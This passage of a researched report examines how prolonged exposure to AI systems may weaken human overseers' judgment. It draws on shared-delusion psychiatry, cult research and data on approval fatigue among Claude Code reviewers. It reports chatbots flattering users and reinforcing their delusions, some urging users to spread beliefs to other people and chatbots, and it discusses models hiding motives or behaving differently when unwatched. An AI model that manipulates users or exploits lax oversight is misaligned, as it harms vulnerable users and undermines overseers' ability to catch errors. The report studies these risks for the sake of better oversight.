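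These results apply only partly to overseers. The participants had no duty to find fault, no guidelines and no colleagues to consult, all of which might protect an overseer. But their twenty ten-minute sessions totaled only three hours and twenty minutes, less than half a working day for a full-time rater. A null result after so little exposure is weak evidence about a year in the job, and an effect that does appear might grow, level off or, like the warm chatbot's appeal, fade with longer use.

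## What does psychiatry know about delusions passed from one person to another?

The trials described so far lasted weeks, but psychiatrists have studied people who lived for years under the influence of someone with a delusion. In a shared delusion, or folie à deux ("madness for two"), one person adopts a delusion from someone close to them. Dohnány and colleagues adapted the term in their phrase "technological folie à deux". If a chatbot's influence is comparable, the old cases could suggest who is vulnerable to it and whether time away from the chatbot restores their judgment.

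The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named the condition *folie à deux* in 1877. They thought it required three things, which Bhutani and Huremovic (2021) summarise in *Folie a Deux*. First, a more active and intelligent person, the inducer, imposes a delusion on a more passive one, the recipient. Second, the two live closely together, cut off from outside influence. Third, the delusion is plausible enough to connect with ordinary experience, hopes and fears. Lasègue and Falret also wrote that people yield to another's madness only if it lets them glimpse a cherished dream, in a passage quoted in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual* (Costa Pereira, 2006). Allan Brooks's supposed mathematical discovery would be such a dream, and so would finding a dead brother.

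*Crime and Folie À Deux* (1956) reports that Lasègue and Falret considered the recipient of a delusion "absurdly credulous" rather than truly psychotic. Yet recipients often gave in only after an exhausting struggle, which indifferent people did not go through. *Étude sur la contagion de la folie* (Pronier, 1892) drew on 104 cases and found that some relatives held out for two or three days and others for months. Pronier thought that grief, lost sleep and endless, fruitless arguments wore them down. Testers may also spend days arguing with an AI system, but they seldom have a relative's reasons to care about the outcome.

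### The four subtypes, and a professor's double life

In 1942 Gralnick divided shared delusions into four subtypes, which Lew-Starowicz (2012) sets out in *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*.

- **Imposed:** a dominant person passes a delusion to a more submissive one, who gives it up once the two are apart.
- **Simultaneous:** two closely connected people, both predisposed to illness, develop the same delusion at the same time.
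- **Communicated:** the recipient resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after separation.
- **Induced:** someone who is already psychotic adds another psychotic person's delusions to their own.

Only the imposed and communicated subtypes involve a delusion passing from an ill person to a healthy one.

Lew-Starowicz treated a 64-year-old retired professor who believed he had led a double life for six years. His wife said that a former colleague drugged him at night, had sex with him and made him sign financial documents. He remembered none of it, and the couple could not produce any of the documents. The colleague wrote to the university's chancellor denying any relationship with him. He still believed the story because he trusted his wife completely.

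In hospital he saw less of his wife and at one point began to doubt the story, even though Lew-Starowicz had lowered his dose of antipsychotic medication. But her daily visits restored his belief in it. When she claimed the other woman had taken him out of the ward, he first denied it, then decided it must have happened if his wife said so. She said she had recordings but would not bring them. Soon after the doctors suggested treating her too, she announced a confidential business trip and persuaded him to discharge himself.

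Lew-Starowicz considered the case close to the imposed subtype and predicted that a longer separation would help, but the professor left before anyone could find out. Like Brooks, the professor kept relying on the source he needed to check, and he went further by trusting it over his own memory. Tests had found some decline in his abstract reasoning, so his case is not clear evidence of what could happen to a healthy person.

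### What reviews of published cases found

Two reviews cover more than sixty years of case reports. *Shared Psychotic Disorder* (Silveira and Seeman, 1995) examined cases published from 1942 to 1993. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) continued the search to 2005, kept 42 of the 64 cases found, and gives a fuller breakdown of the earlier cases.

| | 1942–1993 | 1993–2005 |
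|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 61 | 42 |
| Married or common-law couples | 18 | 22 |
| Parent and child | 19 | 8 |
| Siblings | 18 | 11 |
| Friends | 6 | 1 |
| Socially isolated pairs | 67% or 84% | 64% |
| Recipients with another disorder | 89% | 29% |

Silveira and Seeman's summary of the earlier review gives the share of isolated pairs as 67.3%, but Arnone and colleagues cite the review as finding 84%. The lower figure is probably safer, and it would mean that about two-thirds of the pairs were isolated in both periods. The reviews have no comparison group, such as families in which one person had delusions and nobody else adopted them. Severe mental illness isolates many families, so the figures cannot show how much isolation adds to the risk.

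In the later cases, recipients had lived with the inducer's psychosis for an average of 73 months, or about six years. The time ranged from none to 28 years, and a few very long cases probably raised the average. Arnone and colleagues put the average length of the relationship at 31 months, which can hardly be right for people who were mostly spouses and siblings. Thirty-one years would fit, so the unit may be a misprint. None of these figures measures how long recipients resisted before they adopted the delusion.

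Arnone and colleagues suspect that many recipients would have become ill anyway, and that living with the inducer only determined when. In the later cases, 12 of the 42 recipients had another disorder, including six with schizophrenia. The 89% for the earlier period is less reliable, because the same table describes nearly all of those recipients as having a "pure" shared delusional disorder. Arnone and colleagues also found no significant difference between inducers and recipients in psychiatric history (ten inducers and five recipients) or family history (ten and 12). But with only 42 pairs, this is weak evidence that the two groups were equally vulnerable. *Induced psychotic disorder* (Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman, 1993) reviewed cases published since 1974 and found no further sign that recipients had inherited a predisposition.

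Shared delusions seem to be rare even among people who live with someone deluded. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, point out that many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never adopt their beliefs. Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, cite estimates that shared delusions account for 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, but psychiatrists may miss cases when they treat the person who first had the delusion and never meet the person who adopted it. Bhutani and Huremovic found one pair by accident when a woman in hospital with gastroenteritis demanded an FBI escort home and the person in the next bed, who turned out to be her mother, backed up her story.

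Psychiatric nurses and doctors may be the closest parallel to overseers, since they spend their working days with deluded people and then go home. None of the 103 pairs in the two reviews is listed as a patient and a member of staff. This is mildly reassuring, but case reports are not a survey of staff, and a clinician who came to share a patient's delusion might hide it. People who are not related can also share a delusion. *Folie À Trois* describes a woman who shared one with her sister and with another patient on her psychiatric ward.

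### Does separation cure the recipient?

Lasègue and Falret thought that recipients always recovered if doctors separated them from the inducer. This is true by definition for the imposed subtype, because a recipient who stays deluded after separation no longer fits the subtype. It is more useful to ask how many recipients recover after separation alone, without other treatment.

The reviews cannot show whether separation alone is enough. Arnone and colleagues report that, of the 42 recipients, eight (19%) had separation alone, 13 (31%) had separation with medication, and 26 had medication alone. These add up to 47, so some people must appear in more than one category. More importantly, the figures show which treatments psychiatrists chose, not which ones worked. Arnone and colleagues take the frequent use of medication as a sign that separation is often insufficient, but many psychiatrists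 may have prescribed drugs without waiting to see whether separation was enough.

Suresh Kumar and colleagues treated a mother with schizophrenia and her 20-year-old son, who had believed for four years that the neighbours were using black magic against them. The doctors put the two in separate wards and gave the son no drugs for nearly a week. He got worse, so they started antipsychotics, and he recovered fully within a month. He then moved in with an uncle and stayed well for the ten months of follow-up. The case counts against separation being an automatic cure, though a week is a short trial after four years.

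*Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a man of 38 who shared his mother's delusions about her body and, like her, refused solid food. His delusions faded within days of their separation, but nobody can tell what separation contributed, because he was also taking an antipsychotic and a sedative and already had schizophrenia.

Sometimes the inducer recovers better than the recipient. Schopfer and Eshmawey treated a mother and daughter who had lived in almost complete seclusion for ten years. The mother, who was the inducer, lost her delusions within weeks on medication and a separate ward, while the daughter, treated the same way, improved only partly. Lew-Starowicz cites work by Shiwach and Sobin in which most identical twins with shared delusions improved only briefly or not at all after separation. Twins share their genes as well as their home, so each may have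 become ill independently.

Published cases are a poor guide to the usual outcome. People who share a delusion seldom seek treatment, so doctors mostly see those whose behaviour has attracted attention. Some also leave before anyone can observe the result, as the professor did. A better study would separate pairs before giving medication, where that is safe, and record how many recipients recover. It would also report results separately for recipients with no illness of their own, whose cases are the most relevant to overseers. For now, it seems reasonable to expect separation to help some recipients, but not to count on it once a delusion is established. A later section discusses the separate question of whether moving an overseer to other work would restore their judgment.

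### How the diagnostic manuals changed

ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's manual of diseases, called the condition "induced delusional disorder". A diagnosis required that the recipient adopt a delusion from someone with a psychotic disorder, that the two be unusually close and relatively isolated, and that the recipient have no earlier psychotic disorder. The man whom Andrea and colleagues present as a classic case would not meet the last requirement. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual, had a similar diagnosis called "shared psychotic disorder".

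Nielsen and Osler note that neither diagnosis is listed separately in the current editions. DSM-5 mentions only "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder", as an example within a broader category of psychotic disorders. So the phrase "technological folie à deux" compares a new and poorly understood problem with an old one that psychiatrists no longer treat as a distinct illness. The old observations could still be right, but the familiar French name may make the comparison seem better established than it is.

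### Is a chatbot a partner in a shared delusion?

Several of the classical conditions recur in the chatbot cases. Users may feel close to the chatbot, talk to it for hours each day and withdraw from people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer chatbots because there is no risk of rejection. This preference, they suggest, leaves them fewer chances to test their beliefs against other people's.

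The roles of inducer and recipient fit chatbots and users less well. In the classical account the inducer is ill and imposes a delusion, but a chatbot has no delusion to pass on and usually follows the user's lead. If anything, it resembles the recipient, who is passive, agreeable and too ready to believe. The user would then be the inducer, and Lasègue and Falret's account would explain little about why the user became deluded.

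An agreeable recipient can still make an inducer worse. Costa Pereira reports that the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler thought sharing a delusion reassured both partners and encouraged them to develop it further. When Schopfer and Eshmawey's patients visited each other in hospital, the daughter reinforced her mother's delusions, and the staff had to restrict the visits. Of the psychiatric cases, this is perhaps the closest parallel to a sycophantic chatbot, although the daughter held the beliefs herself.

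Nielsen and Osler reject the comparison as more figurative than accurate. They object that casting the AI as the inducer attributes psychosis to a machine. It also loses Lasègue and Falret's distinction between a truly insane inducer and a merely credulous recipient, because some chatbot users become seriously ill themselves. They also hypothesize that many of the reported cases resemble acute and transient psychotic disorder, which starts suddenly, lasts days or weeks and usually clears up well. If they are right, many chatbot cases develop much faster than the typical shared delusion, which makes the old cases a worse guide to them.

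Dohnány and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say they use the word "beliefs" for a chatbot only to mean its capacity to play the role of someone who has them. They also define folie à deux as two people sharing and mutually reinforcing a delusion, so their comparison does not depend on a delusion passing only from a sick partner to a healthy one.

Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to no one*, extend the reply. They argue that the user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and continuity without believing anything. A chatbot can therefore stabilise a delusion just by remaining coherent and responsive. They acknowledge differences from the classical condition, including that the relationship cannot survive the removal of the chatbot.

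Human cases give some support to mutual reinforcement. Mentjox and colleagues found that inducer and recipient can be hard to tell apart, because they influence each other and sometimes switch roles. They criticised the diagnostic criteria of the time for ignoring this. Bhutani and Huremovic could not determine whether a mother or her daughter had started their shared delusion, since dominance shifted between the two even during the interview. Lew-Starowicz cautions that when roles reverse, doctors should first rule out an independent illness in each person.

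Mutual reinforcement is the more defensible reading. The evidence that users and chatbots influence each other comes mainly from chat logs and simulations, and it does not depend on psychiatry's descriptions of folie à deux. Those old cases are more useful for drawing attention to isolation and dependence, which researchers can miss if they only count sycophantic messages.

Brosnahan and Lipińska also make the more doubtful claim that a chatbot's disagreement does not feel like real opposition, because the chatbot risks nothing by disagreeing. Yet Gemini's verdict ended Brooks's belief in his theory, and an AI that argued against conspiracy theories changed many people's minds. Neither Brooks nor those participants had a long relationship with the AI that contradicted them, so the claim might still hold when someone is attached to the chatbot. Their paper is philosophical and does not test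 the claim.

Their account of denials applies more directly to testers. They describe a user who hears a chatbot deny having feelings and concludes that it is not allowed to admit them. Each further denial then looks to the user like more evidence of a restriction. A tester investigating whether a model conceals its motives has a legitimate reason to distrust what it says about itself, and could slip into the same reasoning. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as how the model behaves when it has no sign of being watched, could show the tester that their suspicion is wrong.

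Most overseers have long contact with an AI system, as the recipients in these cases had with a deluded person, but they lack the isolation and the family bond. Raters who work alone at home under a non-disclosure agreement are closer to being isolated, because even with plenty of company they may be unable to discuss the system with anyone who could correct them. Even so, milder effects are probably a better outcome to look for than a full delusion. According to Costa Pereira, Bleuler thought that long, isolated contact with a deluded person seldom made a healthy partner psychotic, but tended to leave milder traces such as mistrust and overvalued ideas. Reports about hospital patients are unlikely to record such traces, so it is unknown how often they occur.

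## What does research on cults show about the loss of independent judgment?

Shared delusions usually involve two or three people, but many overseers work in teams, so research on how whole groups affect their members' judgment is also relevant. A high-control group, often called a cult, governs its members' beliefs, contacts and daily life. Some researchers describe techniques that could wear down almost anyone's judgment, but others who counted how many people give in to them found that most do not.

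### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

Most accounts of how cults change belief go back to *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961). Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 40 people who had gone through "thought reform", a Chinese Communist programme of forced confession and re-education. Twenty-five were Westerners whom the authorities had imprisoned for alleged spying, and about half of these were missionaries. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through the programme in universities or "revolutionary colleges".

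Lifton identified eight features of such an environment. The most basic is milieu control, or control over what people hear, read and say. In mystical manipulation, leaders stage experiences that appear spontaneous and seem to serve a higher purpose. The demand for purity divides the world into good and evil and makes people feel guilty for falling short, and the cult of confession requires them to admit faults, including invented ones. A "sacred science" is a doctrine that nobody may question. Loaded language reduces hard problems to clichés that stop people from thinking further. "Doctrine over person" requires people to reinterpret any experience that contradicts the doctrine. The last feature, the dispensing of existence, is the belief that only followers have a right to exist.

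Thought reform mostly failed to convert Westerners. Lifton considered only one of the 25 a true convert, and had heard of one or two more among scores of other prisoners. Three or four years after their release, most were more hostile to Communism than they had been before prison. Their distress was worst in the first weeks and months, and for most it had eased a great deal after a year, though fear and guilt often remained.

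Years of imprisonment and coercion produced few lasting converts, so a chatbot seems unlikely to produce many easily. But the released prisoners went home to people who shared their old views, whereas an overseer who has grown too fond of an AI system may stay among colleagues who like it too. The Chinese interviewees are a poor guide to how often thought reform succeeded, because many had left China after reacting badly to it.

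Lifton also found that people's accounts changed over time. One missionary came to describe himself as a hero who had always outwitted his captors, and forgot the moments when he had been weak or deceived. An overseer looking back on a long assignment could be equally sincere and equally mistaken in saying that the system never influenced them.

### From prisons to cults

Most cult members, unlike prisoners, can leave, so later writers had to explain how a group could change people without locking them up. In a 1989 preface to his book, Lifton described a cult as a group in which members come to worship a charismatic leader, are subjected to methods like those of thought reform, and are exploited by those above them.

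The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Janja Lalich put more weight on gradual, hidden change. *Cults in Our Midst* (1995) lists six conditions for it. The group keeps people unaware that it is changing them step by step, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless. It also discourages their old behaviour, rewards the new, and maintains a closed system of logic that allows no criticism. Lalich later proposed "bounded choice", in which members make real decisions but the group has narrowed the options they can imagine taking. Bounded choice is probably the most useful of these ideas for thinking about overseers, because it does not assume that the people affected are captive or foolish.

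The groups in these accounts follow roughly the same sequence. They welcome newcomers warmly, ask for small commitments and then larger ones, separate them from outsiders, teach them a private vocabulary, and treat doubt as a personal fault. The Spectator (1984) reports that hosts in the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, flattered workshop guests and never left them alone. One host told the sociologist Eileen Barker that she had a beautiful nose. The New York Review of Books describes a member who spent 17 hours at a stretch recruiting and selling flowers. He silently chanted "Smash out Satan!" whenever he felt doubt, hunger or homesickness.

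One observer's experience is closer to an overseer's. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes an anthropologist who attended a three-day workshop of the church under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. She saw none of the techniques she expected, but found that the members' friendly, subtle methods had influenced her anyway. A tester who watches for crude manipulation by an AI system could overlook a milder influence in the same way. However, this is one person's account of a single weekend, and the anthropologist did not join the church.

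### How many guests joined the Unification Church?

Barker wanted to know why well-educated young people joined a church that the press accused of brainwashing. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), she explains that she insisted on independent funding and a list of all British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and control groups.

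Barker then followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. According to The Spectator, 4 per cent of the guests were full-time members two years later. Barker notes that a study of 104 potential converts in the United States had very similar results. She concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed.

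This is strong evidence against the idea that such groups can convert anyone, but it does not show that the workshops had no effect. Full-time members had to give up their careers and accept that the church might choose their spouse, so 4% could be a lot for a process that began with a weekend. The guests had also chosen to attend, and some may have been looking for a new faith. Barker did not have a comparison group of similar guests at a less intense event, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the result was due to the workshop and how much to the guests' existing inclinations.

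Neither percentage applies to overseers, because they are taking a job rather than looking for a religion. But overseers would also vary widely in how they respond to the same pressure, so a company that finds most of its testers unaffected by a system should not assume that all of them are unaffected.

### The dispute over brainwashing

Brainwashing became a popular explanation for cult membership after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that most of those who accepted it were psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists tended to reject it.

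The two sides relied on accounts from different people. Supporters mostly listened to former members, especially those whom "deprogrammers" had kidnapped and held until they renounced the group. Former members who left voluntarily were much less critical of their group. Interviews with current members have the opposite weakness, since people who still believe may deny harm or fail to notice it.

The definition of thought reform was also too broad by itself. *Extreme Influence* defines it as a programme capable of substantially changing behaviour and attitudes through coercion, persuasion or group influence. This would cover much of education and military training, so supporters need further criteria to distinguish the sinister cases. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, adds that the theory was convenient for almost everyone except the groups' members, because it relieved other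 people of responsibility for what had happened. That is a reason to examine the theory carefully, but it does not show that the theory is wrong.

A board of the American Psychological Association (1987) declined to accept a report on deceptive persuasion from a task force that Singer had chaired. The board wrote in a memo that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" needed for the association's approval. Rejecting one report did not show that the theory was false, but some opponents of the theory treated the memo as final. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a claim that the memo left no real division among academics.

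In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a man charged with mail fraud wanted to argue that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded expert testimony on thought reform in cults because scientists did not generally accept the theory, though it allowed evidence about the man's state of mind.

By then the dispute was largely about whether a group can override a person's will. Courts need an answer because they have to decide who is responsible. The answer matters much less for oversight, because a rater who freely comes to prefer a flattering model will skew its training as much as one who was manipulated into preferring it.

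### When Prophecy Fails

An overseer who has vouched for a system may later have to admit that it is unsafe. For decades the best-known study of how believers react to being wrong was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had warned her that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

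No saucers came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had avoided publicity until then, began telephoning newspapers. Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. In his account, the followers had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy, so they defended it and looked for converts to reassure themselves.

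Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with the researchers' newly unsealed notes and with magazines of the time. The group sought converts for months before the predicted flood. Martin's follower Charles Laughead published the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September 1954, although *When Prophecy Fails* says nobody printed it. After the prophecy failed, the group dissolved, and Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected saucers to pick her up. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

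The notes also show that the researchers helped create what they were studying. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him out, and when Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help, Laughead gave a passionate speech about keeping faith. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

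Kelly's evidence seriously undermines the book, but some of his conclusions go too far. Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from aliens, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally renounced the prophecy. The believers seem to have dropped one failed prediction and kept the outlook that had made it plausible. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the study. Laboratory experiments also support cognitive dissonance, and Kelly's archival evidence does not address them. But the studies he cites of other groups with failed prophecies support his case. A Pentecostal group did not start looking for converts after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm.

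Overseers may therefore be more willing to abandon a mistaken judgment than the famous story suggests. Like Martin, they might also give up a specific claim, such as that a model never lies, but keep their general trust in the model. Riecken's example is relevant to testers as well, because a tester who plays a character in a long conversation with a model can draw out the behaviour they expected to find, and then report it as the model's own.

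### Does a chatbot work like a high-control group?

Long chatbot use resembles the sequence described by cult researchers in some respects, but it lacks several features that give a group influence over its members.

| Feature | High-control group | Long chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Warm welcome | Recruiters flatter guests and keep them company | The chatbot approves of most of what the user says, at any hour |
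| Small commitments | A talk leads to a weekend, then a longer stay, then full-time membership | Practical questions can lead to long personal conversations |
| Separation | Leaders restrict contact with outsiders | Some users withdraw from sceptics, but nobody stops them from asking one |
| Private vocabulary | Leaders supply the terms | User and chatbot invent terms together |
| Doubt | Members treat it as a fault and may report it | The chatbot often soothes it |
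| Leader | A person whom members revere | None, though some users revere the chatbot |
| Peer pressure | Constant | None, unless users find each other |
| Leaving | Can cost friends, home or safety | Can cost a companion or a cherished belief |

The constant approval in the chat logs described earlier works differently from approval in a cult, though it looks like the closest parallel between the two. In Lifton's account, a group gains power by making members feel guilty and then deciding when to forgive them, so members have to change to win its approval. A sycophantic chatbot approves of people as they are, so it can strengthen almost any belief but is poorly suited to imposing a particular one.

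The Unification Church member and Allan Brooks also dealt with their doubts differently, but neither got an independent answer. The church member chanted to drive his doubts away, while Brooks told ChatGPT about his and it reassured him.

The main difference is control of communication, which Lifton thought the whole environment depended on. A chatbot cannot stop its user from calling a friend, and Brooks escaped his delusion by consulting a different chatbot. Lifton also warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", since many fairly moderate environments show some of his eight features. An ambitious start-up or a strict orchestra might match several, so a list of matches is weak evidence.

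### Shared beliefs about chatbots

Some chatbot users share mystical beliefs about AI with each other on Reddit, Discord and other sites. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, named these beliefs "Spiralism". Gizmodo's *The cult of the chatbot is rising* describes believers who exchange codes and symbols generated by their chatbots. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, these beliefs often began with long conversations in which users asked a chatbot about its identity or consciousness. Some chatbots then told users that they had a special role and should spread the ideas to other people and to other chatbots.

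Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but this number is very uncertain because it comes from online posts, from which it is hard to tell how firmly anyone believes or how many accounts are run as a game. The group lacks a cult's organisation. Cult researcher Matthew Remski, quoted in CultNEWS101 (2025), calls it "a shared spiritual hobby" with a powerful agitator.

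Similar symbols appeared in apparently unconnected accounts. Believers may have copied them from posts, or chatbots with similar training may have produced them independently for many people. The second possibility matters for oversight because a model could lead two colleagues to the same high opinion of it, even if they have never discussed it with each other.

Online groups can also counter delusions. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that the moderators of r/accelerate, a forum for AI enthusiasts, banned people who believed they had created a god or become one. Enthusiasm for AI evidently did not stop the moderators from recognising delusions. Michigan Public describes a Discord group in which former believers support each other and help with reality testing, the checking of beliefs against other people or independent evidence.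 One member, James, had thought he was talking to a "digital god" and said every prompt gave him a rush of dopamine.

### When colleagues share an attachment

A workplace can have some of the features of a cult that a chatbot lacks. An AI company has leaders whom staff may admire, colleagues whose respect they want, and a salary they would lose by leaving. It may also have a private vocabulary and a belief that its work is historically important. These features don't make a company a cult, because staff go home in the evening, read criticism of their employer and can find other jobs. A shared purpose can also make people more careful. But if a team has grown fond of a model, a member who distrusts it may also have to disagree with friends.

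No published study seems to have measured how common shared attachment is among such staff. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) discusses 43 cases of AI-associated delusion, some in users who thought they were in contact with a higher power, and warns that it is hard to know who might hold such beliefs. A milder attachment would be even harder to notice, particularly if all the staff shared it.

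The main danger is that colleagues make the same errors. If five reviewers each miss 20% of a model's faults and their errors are independent, all five will miss only about one fault in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared attachment that makes the whole team miss the same faults, all five will miss about one fault in ten, even though each reviewer's individual miss rate is still 20%.

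A developer could look for this by extending the blind test suggested earlier for a single overseer, with outsiders judging the same unlabelled answers as its own team. If the team were consistently more lenient than the outsiders, and more so the longer its members had worked on the model, shared attachment would be one plausible explanation. Experienced staff might also be more lenient because they know which oddities are harmless, so the test would need to include answers with known faults. Some staff may recognise a favourite model by its style even without its name, which would make the test less blind.

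It also matters whom people can tell about their doubts. Members of the Unification Church could not easily talk to outsiders, whom they thought satanic, or to fellow members, who might feel obliged to report them. Barker found that members would tell her things they could not discuss with either group, because she knew the church well but did not belong to it. A reviewer bound by a non-disclosure agreement could be in a similar position if all their colleagues are enthusiasts.

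## How does daily reviewing and rating of AI output change the reviewer?

Approving the same kinds of request hundreds of times can also make overseers worse at their job, even if they don't share a belief with colleagues or grow fond of a system. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong answer when it appears. Complacency develops more slowly. People watch a system less closely because it has usually been right, so they may never look at the wrong answer.

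### Why a reliable system is hard to check

Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day from an AI agent, and one in 500 contains a serious error, or about one per five-day week. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends more than four hours a week checking for that one error. Glancing at each request for two seconds would take about 17 minutes a week.

Reviewers soon come to think a quick glance is enough. After two days, 67% of such reviewers would not have met a serious error, and 37% would get through their first 500 requests without one. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time, and may never hear about their mistakes if the damage appears months later or in someone else's work. Careful reviewers may learn to distrust their own suspicions. If they catch 80% of the serious errors but also object to 1% of the harmless requests, about six in seven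 of their objections will be mistaken.

Some of this relaxation is sensible. If a glance catches nothing, careful checking in this example saves time overall only when a missed error would take more than about five hours to fix. Recovering from a command that deletes a company's database would clearly take longer than that, while renaming a badly named file clearly wouldn't. But reviewers spend their own time checking, and other people often have to deal with the errors they miss, so reviewers have a reason to check less than they should. Better systems can make this worse. If the agent improves to one serious error in 5,000 requests, a reviewer who checks just as carefully spends more than 40 hours checking per error and sees one only every ten weeks.

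### Testers who approved a dangerous command

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes its test of how well people catch a rare error. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

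About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. A decline this fast looks more like habit or tiredness than slow erosion, and a break might reverse it. Part of the difference may not be a decline, because testers who clicked through quickly were probably more likely to reach 50 requests.

The experiment had no group for whom dangerous commands were common, so it shows that people miss rare errors but not how much the rarity matters. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most manual approvals with its classifier, so a poor human result supported its case. But the testers caught so few errors that real reviewers could catch several times as many and still miss most of them. At the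 testers' rate, the reviewer in the example would let through about 43 of the 50 serious errors they met in a year.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, since most requests are probably harmless. It is more telling that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because people may reject a safe plan when they want something else. Still, users who reject that many plans have not become generally submissive to the agent, and seem only to have stopped reading permission requests.

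According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off the agent's permission requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

### Do experienced users supervise agents better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of what long experience does. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure is more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

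Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which beginners approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and watching the agent may be better supervision than clicking through hundreds of requests. A person who reads the agent's work as a whole can notice that it is solving the wrong problem, which no single request would reveal.

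The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. People who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing one, but those who have switched approvals off can only interrupt, so some of the increase comes from the change of settings, however closely people are watching. People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons, and nobody measured how many errors the interruptions prevented.

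The figures also compare different people. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. To find out whether experience improves supervision, a researcher would have to follow the same users over time and see whether they catch more or fewer planted errors.

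Some of the growing trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people stepping in less because the agent needed less help. Among Anthropic's business customers, however, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably true, but it means people oversee a smaller share of the work that is hardest to judge.

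People who review AI output daily spend far more time with AI than participants in the trials of chatbot companionship did. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, six times as long as participants in the four-week warmth trial spent with their chatbot in total.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens to review as AI produces more of the work. It follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

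Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

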